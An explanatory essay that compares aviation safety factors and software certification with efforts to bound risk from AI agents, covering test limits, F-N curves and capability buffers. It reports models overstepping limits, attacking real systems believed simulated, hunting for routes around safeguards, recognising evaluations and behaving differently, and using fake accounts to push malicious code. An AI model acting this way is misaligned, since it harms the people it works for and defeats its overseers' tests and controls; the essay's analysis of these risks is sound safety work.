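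Erratic failures are easier to guard against in one respect, because copies of a model can check each other. If each of three copies makes an independent mistake 10 percent of the time, at least two will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. A vote doesn't help if all three share the same bias. The copies also have to work separately. Vaid's agents often behaved well alone, but many stopped doing so after seeing a teammate's work.

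The incidents with Mythos Preview don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic found that earlier versions of the model were mostly trying to finish a user's task by means the user wouldn't have wanted. Their actions were organised enough to get past obstacles, but the goal they served ended with the task. Such a model can cause serious harm without a lasting plan against people if it has a difficult task, a harmful way of completing it and the ability to carry it out.

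### When a model recognises a test

Nearly all the evidence that newer models behave better comes from tests. If a model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is. This is a bigger concern for more capable models, which may be better at recognizing tests.

Anthropic used methods that read Mythos Preview's internal activity, as well as its text, to check whether the model recognised tests. It found evidence that the model considered that it might be in a test, without mentioning it, in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic regards this rate as low enough that, together with other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual cases. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure doesn't show whether recognition is increasing.

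A simple calculation gives some support to Anthropic's view. Suppose the model recognises 29 percent of tests at random and always behaves well in those. Its true rate of misbehaviour is then only about 1.4 times the measured rate. But recognition may not be random, because the tests that give a model a chance to do something terrible may also be the least realistic. If only 50 of 1,000 tests offer such a chance and the model recognises all 50, developers could measure a rate of zero whatever the model would do outside the tests, even though it recognised only a small share of the 1,000.

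Test recognition especially distorts comparisons between model generations. If an old model never recognises tests and a new one recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour halves even if the new model is otherwise no better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the AISI tests, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic also found some concerning hints of test recognition in Opus 4.8, one of the models whose results had improved.

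A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents with a faulty network connection, the models' instructions said that everything around them was simulated. A model that accepts this may attack a real system because it thinks the system is part of the exercise. Such incidents may therefore overstate how badly a model would behave if it understood that the consequences were real. They are still serious failures, because a safe agent should notice when it has left the exercise.

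Researchers can partly correct for the effect on test results when models recognise that they are being tested. In a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a variant of the model with the internal signs of this recognition suppressed. This improves on asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested, but it depends on how well researchers can identify those signs, and suppressing them may also change other behaviour.

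Tests can also miss a problem because they don't resemble real work. Anthropic had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, and the worst incidents with Mythos Preview occurred in such sessions. The company admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let its staff use them. This is direct evidence for premise 4, because ordinary use exposed behaviour that the checks had missed. It is also evidence that monitoring can find some of what testing misses, at least when the failures aren't catastrophic.

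### Low risk because of limited ability

Even if tests can't settle how a model is inclined to behave, developers can argue that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument. One of its main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue harmful aims unnoticed. It also argues that hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misbehaviour the company knows about.

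METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the document. It had already carried out a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence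 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but they report that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement is among the strongest recent evidence for the freedom argument, although it concerns a model that they consider low-risk. If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, that reason weakens as capability improves. Alignment training and safeguards would have to take its place. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't think they had done so yet, but that doesn't mean they never could. Weak evidence of alignment is not evidence of misalignment, and the measured behaviour of many recent models has improved.

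Anthropic's own confidence also declined somewhat. The system card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the August document, Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also lists the possibility that capabilities and inclinations will change suddenly as models grow. If they do, even a long series of well-behaved models would be a poor guide to how the next one will behave.

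## What a safety margin is in aviation, and whether an AI agent can have one

If a model's abilities can change suddenly, its developers need room for error. Aircraft designers need it too, because they can't know exactly how strong each wing will be or how violent a gust it will meet. They measure that room with a safety factor, which is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load they planned for, and a safety margin, which is the difference between those loads. Both measures depend on assumptions that hold for wings but often fail for AI agents.

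### Limit load and ultimate load

Designers start from the limit load, which the aviation safety reference SKYbrary defines in *Limit Load* (2022) as the highest load expected in service. US and European rules require every part of the structure to bear it without permanent deformation. For large airliners, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies a safety factor of 1.5 to the limit load unless another rule specifies otherwise, and European rules use the same factor. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of the rules, still listed this section in July 2026. Multiplying the limit load by the safety factor gives the ultimate load, which the structure must generally bear for at least three seconds without failing, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*.

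For example, a wing might have a limit load of 2.5 g, or two and a half times the lift it produces in level flight. It must then bear 3.75 g, which leaves a margin of 1.25 g. If an unexpectedly strong gust loads the wing to 3.2 g, it may stay slightly bent, and mechanics will have to inspect it, but it shouldn't break. Manufacturers check this by bending a real wing on the ground. When Boeing tested the 777 this way in 1995, the wings broke at 1.54 times the limit load.

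The safety factor of 1.5 covers ordinary variation in loads, materials and workmanship. Suppose a storm loads a wing 20 percent beyond the limit load, and a poor batch of metal has made the wing 15 percent weaker than designed. The wing needs a factor of 1.2/0.85, or about 1.41, so it holds. If careless riveting takes away 10 percent of the remaining strength, the wing needs a factor of about 1.57, and it breaks.

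Even with a factor of 1.5, manufacturers therefore need to know the loads. The US rules require them to validate their methods of calculating loads with in-flight measurements, unless they can show the methods are reliable. *CS 25.301 Loads*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also includes guidance on this validation.

The method also assumes that engineers know what kind of load might break the structure and can compare load and strength on one scale. For a wing, both are forces. And it assumes that nothing is searching for the weakest point. A gust may strain a bad rivet, but only by chance.

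### The Comet and the 737 MAX

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a large safety margin against excess cabin pressure but not against metal fatigue. It entered service in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it to twice the working pressure. According to the 1955 report of the public inquiry, the company believed that a cabin that survived such a test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

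Fatigue is the growth of cracks in metal under repeated loads that are each too small to break it. To investigate the crashes, government engineers put another Comet in a water tank and pressurised its cabin repeatedly to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a crack that had started near the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

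De Havilland had run its own repeated-pressure test in 1953, and the test section had lasted about 16,000 cycles. But the company had earlier loaded the same section to twice the working pressure to test its static margin. That load had stretched the metal around the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue, so the section outlasted the cabins that carried passengers, and the 1953 test overstated their fatigue life.

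In the Boeing 737 MAX, the fault was in a control function rather than in the strength of the structure. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing's hazard assessment had considered movements of up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, about four times as much. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total. (The payment agent that sends $500 a thousand times gets round its limit in the same way.)

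In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on each of two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it moved the tail but did not simulate the sensor failure or the resulting alarms. The wings and tail met the strength rules, but those rules did not cover software that could steer a structurally sound aircraft into the ground.

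De Havilland measured pressure but underestimated the effect of applying it repeatedly. Boeing identified the hazard but then gave the function more power than its assessment had covered. Boeing's mistake is more familiar in AI, because companies often give an existing model new tools or permissions, and tests of the model without them may no longer apply.

### Safety reserves for learned systems

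Some engineers have tried to define a safety margin for learned systems. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, lets θ stand for whatever developers don't know about the conditions a system will meet, such as how common a disease is among its future patients. R(h, θ) is the risk of system h under conditions θ, and R\*(θ) is the lowest risk that any system could achieve if its developers knew θ. Developers then choose h to keep one of these quantities small:

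- the worst ratio, max over θ of R(h, θ)/R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor
- the worst difference, max over θ of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin

Suppose a company has to choose between two warehouse robots. The table gives collisions per 1,000 trips, and the last row describes a condition the company hasn't considered.

| Floor | Best possible | Robot A | Robot B |
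|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wet | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Icy | 10 | 20 | 80 |

If 95 percent of trips are on dry floors and the rest on wet ones, robot A averages 1.55 collisions and robot B averages 2.2. Ordinary training minimises the average, so it would favour robot A. But robot B does better on Varshney's ratio, because it is at most twice as bad as the best possible robot, while robot A is up to three times as bad. Choosing robot B is sensible if nobody knows how often the floor will be wet.

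Then a freezer door breaks and the floor ices over. Robot B is now eight times as bad as the best possible robot, while robot A is still at most three times as bad. The company chose the wrong robot because the range of conditions it considered did not include ice. The calculation protects against any condition within the range, but developers have to choose the range by other means. Choosing a very wide range doesn't solve the problem, because the worst case may then be so bad that no useful system passes. The insulin pump had this problem, since its only provably safe dose was none.

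Varshney's ratio also differs from an aircraft's safety factor, which compares strength with load, so that a value above 1 means the structure holds. Varshney's ratio compares a system with the best one available. Robot B could match the best possible robot on a wet floor and still hit something four times in every 1,000 trips. That may be far too often if it hits people, so developers need a separate limit on the risk itself.

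*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety margin" in yet another sense, to mean the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on the open road. If a detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians in training and 96 percent in traffic, the difference is three percentage points. This shortfall is useful to measure, but engineers want to reduce it, whereas they usually want a wing's margin to be large. They also can't know it exactly until the cars are in traffic.

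A model's confidence can sometimes serve as a more direct kind of margin. Many classifiers draw a boundary between two answers, and developers can have a person check every case close to it. Varshney points out that this works only where there were plenty of training examples. Elsewhere, a case can lie far from the boundary and still get the wrong answer, so Varshney recommends that a person always examine rare combinations of features, however confident the model is.

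### An agent that tries every route

The third assumption behind aircraft margins may also fail for an AI agent with a goal. Suppose there are 1,000 routes to a database that an agent must not open, and each has a lock with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty. An agent that tries one route at random gets in 0.1 percent of the time. An agent that can try all of them gets in whenever at least one lock is faulty, which happens 63 percent of the time. If engineers apply a safety factor of 1.5, reducing each lock's chance of a fault to one in 1,500, the second agent still gets in 49 percent of the time.

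A safeguard that is strong enough against accidents may be much too weak against a capable agent that tries to get past it, even if the agent does so only to complete its task. Most agents don't try every possible way past a safeguard, and monitoring might stop one that did, but in several of the 2026 incidents, models met an obstacle and looked for a way around it.

An agent can still have a safety margin in a quantity that something outside it limits. If a company can absorb a loss of $30,000 a month, and its bank blocks payments by the agent beyond $20,000 a month, the company has a safety factor of 1.5. The agent's intelligence doesn't change that figure, provided that money can leave only through the company's account at that bank and the loss can't exceed the payments. But the agent might also sign a contract that commits the company to paying $5 million, so the company needs a separate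 limit on contracts, which it can't work out from the limit on payments.

### Buffers below a dangerous capability

AI companies have tried to build margins into their safety frameworks, which identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a company should have in place before its models reach them. Tests are imprecise and infrequent, so a company can set its warning level below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and for a buffer equal to sixfold growth. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model just below the warning level in one round should not have reached the dangerous level by the next.

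A safety margin for an AI agent would be more like the margin on an airliner's speed limit than the margin on its wing strength. Test pilots fly a new type of aircraft faster than any airline may fly it, so its manufacturer has evidence about what happens somewhat beyond the limit. AI developers can't get the equivalent evidence without training the model they are worried about. They could train it in isolation, but the isolation would have to contain a model whose abilities they don't yet know.

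A buffer also depends on two assumptions. The first is that tests bring out everything a model can do. They may not, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. The second is that capability grows fairly smoothly with whatever the company measures. If the ability to carry out a cyberattack appears suddenly between two rounds of tests, a buffer in computing power may give no warning.

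A company can have a good buffer for one ability and none for another, so every framework covers only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. For instance, tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons give little information about whether it will find a way out of its test environment.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on a general measure of progress, so it wouldn't need a list of dangers. Large language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining they learn to predict text, and then reinforcement learning improves how they solve problems and respond to people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining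 loss, and lower is better for both.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published the company's own figures. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

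Perplexity has an advantage over most benchmarks because models don't quickly reach the maximum score. It also helps estimate how large a buffer would have to be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A buffer of 0.022 would have lasted a year at the old pace but would last about seven weeks at the new one, which is little time to test a model, let alone invent a safeguard.

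Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on a general capability score that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

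Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think an auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and that it could be unclear whether some changes in training count as cheating.

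The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

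If research continued while a limit held, unused progress would build up. Suppose the limit lasts six months and research proceeds at a pace that would otherwise reduce the loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit is lifted, the next model's loss could fall by 0.078 in a single step, more than three times the buffer of 0.022. Larsen and colleagues consider this a significant problem and would prefer a proposal that also restricts the build-up. They still support the limit because they think the benefit of the extra time could outweigh the harm from the later jump, and that strengthening a weak standard is easier than creating one from nothing.

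That is a reasonable case for a speed limit, but the limit isn't a safety margin. Nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous, so nobody can calculate how far a given limit is from that level. Altman and Brockman's condition about monitoring is closer to a wing's safety margin because it compares what a model can do with what people can detect, but perplexity and the ability to monitor aren't measured on the same scale.

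Kaplan also suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring could provide the missing scale. Suppose a developer instructs a model to sabotage some code without being noticed, and the monitoring system misses 1 percent of attempts. If the developer can accept missing up to 5 percent, it has a safety factor of 5 for that kind of sabotage. It could repeat the test with each new model to see how the factor changes. But the factor would be too high if the model didn't try its hardest in the test, and it would cover only the kinds of sabotage the developer thought to try.

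### What aviation did about unknown failures

Supporters of the freedom argument can use the Comet to argue that a margin protects against more of a known load, but may be useless against a new kind of failure introduced by a new ability. De Havilland could have raised its safety factor further and still not have known how many flights a cabin could survive. If each generation of AI agents can do things that no earlier one could, some of their failures will be of kinds that nobody has measured. This is a strong argument against relying on any single margin, however large.

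Unknown kinds of failure are a weaker argument for impossibility, because aviation has met them and learned to manage them. After the Comet crashes, engineers began routinely fatigue-testing complete airframes during development. Later rules required designers to assume that cracks exist and to show that a damaged structure will hold until an inspection finds them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots' controls. The eCFR now also has a section on how systems and structures interact, which was not in the 2010 edition. In each case engineers dealt with the new kind of failure directly and left the factor of safety at 1.5.

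But hundreds of people died before engineers understood the two failures, and learning from them depended on favourable conditions. Authorities could ground every Comet and every 737 MAX while most other airliners kept flying. Investigators could recover wreckage and reproduce the failures in a tank or a simulator. Their findings also applied to later aircraft, since metal cracks for the same reasons in each one.

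Some of these conditions hold for AI. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release and paused training after an incident, which is roughly equivalent to grounding a fleet. Developers can also replay an agent's session from a complete record, which is better evidence than most crash investigators get. But developers have less time. If it takes a year to understand a new kind of failure and a company releases a model every three months, four generations may have the fault before anyone knows how to fix it. A lesson about one model also may not apply to its successor, because training can produce a different mechanism behind the same behaviour. And if people copy a model's weights, no authority can be sure it has grounded every copy.

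The most important condition is that somebody survives to learn from the first failure. When an agent deletes a customer database, the company can repair and study the damage, so AI developers can follow aviation's example for failures of that size. Yudkowsky's objection is about failures that nobody would be left to investigate. For those, developers need evidence before the first accident, and a margin against known loads provides only part of it. Aircraft engineers face a smaller version of this problem with faults that no strength test covers, such as a false sensor reading. They set a maximum rate for such faults, about one in a billion flight hours for those that could destroy the aircraft.

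## How rare failures must be, and what testing can show

Under premise 5 of the freedom argument, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be for people to tolerate it. AI could in principle kill far more people than any air crash, so its developers might have to meet a stricter limit than aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours, and show in advance that they had met it. But nobody has shown by testing that airliner software meets even the existing limit.

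### Curves of tolerable risk

Regulators of chemical plants and dams sometimes plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. The line on such a graph, called an F-N curve, gives the highest tolerable frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths. Yao uses the standard form,

F × N^α ≤ k

where k sets how strict the rule is overall and α sets how fast tolerance falls as accidents get larger. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare, which makes sense if one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Dutch guidance for chemical plants has used an exponent of 2, while British guidance implies about 1.

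Suppose people will tolerate one accident with 1,000 deaths in ten million years. The curve then gives these limits for larger accidents:

| Deaths | Tolerable chance per year, α = 1 | Tolerable chance per year, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^7 | 1 in 10^7 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^13 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 10^19 |

Even the looser limit allows an event that kills a billion people only once in about 700 times the age of the universe. The stricter limit is a million times lower, and no experiment can determine which exponent is right. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) treat the tolerable failure rate as a value judgement and compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many deaths a society will accept in return for mobility. They want a public authority to set the rate before anyone tests the system.

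A curve can also give absurd results when applied to something it wasn't designed for. Air crashes that kill at least a hundred people happen about once a year worldwide. The curve above, with an exponent of 1, allows one such accident every million years, so aviation as a whole exceeds the limit by a factor of about a million. But regulators draw such curves for single sites, not global industries. Anyone who applies one to AI has to decide whether it covers one model, one company or every AI system in the world.

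The curve also leaves out benefits. Suppose that each year an AI system adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, but its medical research lowers the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by one in 100,000. The system breaks both limits in the table, yet it makes a disaster of that size less likely overall. So we can't derive a tolerable failure rate from the size of the possible harm alone. But the benefit may be as uncertain as the risk, so a promised benefit doesn't justify every risky system.

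### Yao's convergence theorem

Yao uses the curve to prove that the required error rate tends to zero as capability grows. Let D(C) be the damage a system of capability C could do, and let the tolerable probability of catastrophe be proportional to D(C)^(−α). Let ε be the system's alignment error, roughly the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. Let f(ε) be the resulting probability of catastrophe, which never falls as ε rises.

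Any fixed error ε₀ gives a fixed probability of catastrophe, f(ε₀). As the system becomes more capable, D(C) grows without bound, so the tolerable probability eventually drops below f(ε₀) and ε₀ is no longer acceptable. The required error must therefore tend to zero.

The proof works only if harm grows without bound. Yao states the theorem for any tolerance that keeps decreasing as capability grows, but a decreasing tolerance isn't enough, because it can fall forever from one in a thousand towards one in a million without approaching zero. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people alive, the limit with an exponent of 1 is about one in 10^14 per year and doesn't shrink any further. Counting everyone who might have lived later would make the limit much smaller.

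The proof also assumes that every error rate above zero brings some chance of catastrophe, and that this chance doesn't depend on how people deploy the system. But a bank's cap on an agent's payments, for example, can stop even frequent errors from bankrupting a company. When the tolerable error rate falls, developers can reduce errors or make them less likely to cause a catastrophe, but Yao's theorem leaves out the second option.

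### One in a billion of what?

US regulators derived aviation's limit from the accident record, not from an F-N curve. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new airliners to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults in ten million hours. They then assumed that about a hundred possible faults could destroy an airliner, so they allowed each fault once in a billion hours.

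According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a critical system that just meets the limit has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the limit reasonable because each aircraft has many such systems.

Yao applies aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to decisions instead of hours. An AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions fails every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. The arithmetic is correct, but this system makes 3.6 million decisions an hour, so its hourly failure rate is 3.6 million times the aviation limit. Yao also counts every failure as catastrophic, although most unsafe decisions would do much less damage.

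Flight software already has to meet extremely low failure rates per decision. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, consider a program that reads its inputs ten times a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This means it can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10^15. Passengers rely on such programs every day, so a requirement this strict is not necessarily impossible to meet, but it is much harder to find out whether a program meets it.

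### Why testing falls short

If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−pn), which is roughly 5 percent when pn is 3. So after n hours without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of flying one aircraft continuously.

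Butler and Finelli make a similar calculation for the ten-hour flight. A program that barely met the requirement would fail once in about ten billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that such computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. If the person began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

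t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. Someone who was already nearly certain that the program was excellent could reach a higher probability, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier belief, which needs its own evidence.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make failures rare enough, because common faults appear first and rare ones remain. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, about twelve times as much testing made failures only 3.7 times rarer. They also cite a study of some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

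Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if failures were independent. Proving that failures are independent is as hard as the original problem. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers would probably not see it in a century of running them. The same difficulty arises when AI models check each other's work.

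Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their earlier paper still held after two decades. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more hours, but this shifted the doubt to the test itself, for example to whether the program checking the answers can recognise a wrong one. They also rejected the common reading that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all software. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

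Engineers can also require less reliability from the software. According to a 1993 paper, British guidance for nuclear plants told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that figure by running about 30,000 demands without a failure, and separate protection must provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs.

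### Ten million copies of a model

AI developers can accumulate test hours quickly by running many copies of a model at once, but the formula is valid only if each hour is an independent sample of the conditions the model will face. Ten million copies accumulate three billion hours in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. If the hours meet this requirement and no copy causes a catastrophe in that time, the formula puts the rate of catastrophes below one per billion hours.

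The Comet airliner shows what can go wrong with this assumption. If 10,000 new Comets had each made one flight, they would probably all have landed safely, without revealing the metal fatigue that destroyed two actual Comets after about a thousand flights each. Ten million copies of a model that run for two weeks likewise cover only two weeks of history, and may never encounter a financial crash or a project that lasts a year. If the model has a flaw that appears only in a financial crash, every copy has it, and they may all fail on the same day.

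People also change how they use a model, connecting it to new tools and giving it tasks that nobody attempted in the first two weeks. When developers release a new version, evidence about the old one counts for less, because even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, as Littlewood and Strigini warn in their 1993 paper.

Testing may also differ from ordinary use because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Developers can avoid part of this problem by counting hours of real use, but then the public bears the risk. Someone also has to notice the failures. If a model hides a flaw in a bank's software and nobody finds it for a year, those two weeks will look free of failures.

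Even if none of these problems arose, running more copies wouldn't shorten the testing needed for the worst failures. Ten million copies that each failed catastrophically once in a billion hours would together cause a catastrophe every 100 hours. If people can accept at most one catastrophe from the whole fleet in T years, each of M copies may fail catastrophically at most once in M × T years. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 × M × T copy-years without such a failure, and M copies need 3T years to accumulate them, however large M is. A developer who wants to show that its fleet will cause less than one catastrophe a century would have to run the fleet for three centuries without one.

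A large fleet is still excellent for measuring common failures that do little harm, such as mistakes in one user's spreadsheet, but developers need another kind of evidence for the failures in premise 5.

### Certifying how people build the software

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, aviation authorities judge how a company develops its software and do not require a statistical demonstration of the failure rate. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function failed. The number of objectives the developers have to meet then ranges from 71 for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft (Level A) to none for software whose failure would have no effect on safety (Level E).

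The developers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code to a requirement. Level A testing must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose reverse thrust should start only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot pulls a lever. Testers change the ground signal alone, then the lever alone, and check that each change affects whether reverse thrust starts. Someone other than the programmer must confirm many of the results.

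These steps do not produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier edition of the standard, according to which methods for estimating one "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording about attempts to predict reliability from development data. Littlewood and Strigini objected that authorities were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that couldn't demonstrate it. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it will succeed next time is only 11/12, about 92 percent. In 2011 they added that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, not that it fails at a particular rate.

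Even so, Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes don't contradict this, because the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. Butler and Finelli had predicted that without a major change in methods, disasters involving life-critical computers would almost certainly become more frequent, but this has not happened with airliners. They were right that nobody could prove the failure rate in advance, but the software has been safe enough without that proof.

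DO-178C would be difficult to apply to a learned system. Engineers can point to the lines of code that control reverse thrust, but no identifiable set of weights in a neural network corresponds to "stop for pedestrians". Developers can document their data and tests, but they can't trace each requirement through the network.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate instead. To test a car's emergency braking, for example, engineers would take a picture of a pedestrian, add random glare or noise many times, and record the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time. They would fit a normal distribution to these scores and use it to estimate how often the wrong answer would win. Finally, they would average the estimates over many pictures and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

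The method looks useful for moderate failure rates, but not for the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl adopt in their example. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures to keep the sampling error to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The normal distribution also has to be accurate about six standard deviations from the average, where engineers would have almost no data to check it. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were within 1 percent of exact results on small networks, but an error of even 0.01 percentage points is 100,000 times the limit. They acknowledge that the scores often don't follow a normal distribution when language models read text with typing errors, and that the method does not cover deliberate attacks.

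### The accident record

The safety record of airliners is close to what regulators aimed for. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) gives a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one in 32 million hours from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather. This is lower than the one in ten million hours that regulators allowed for all system faults together. It is well above one in a billion hours, but that limit applies to a single type of fault.

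By Barak's figure, about 99.99999 percent of flights (seven nines) end without a fatal accident. Yao gives aviation about six nines but doesn't say whether this refers to flights or hours. Neither figure is precise, because fatal accidents are so rare. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, so Barak's rate implies two or three fatal accidents a year. At that rate, about one year in nine would have five or more by chance alone.

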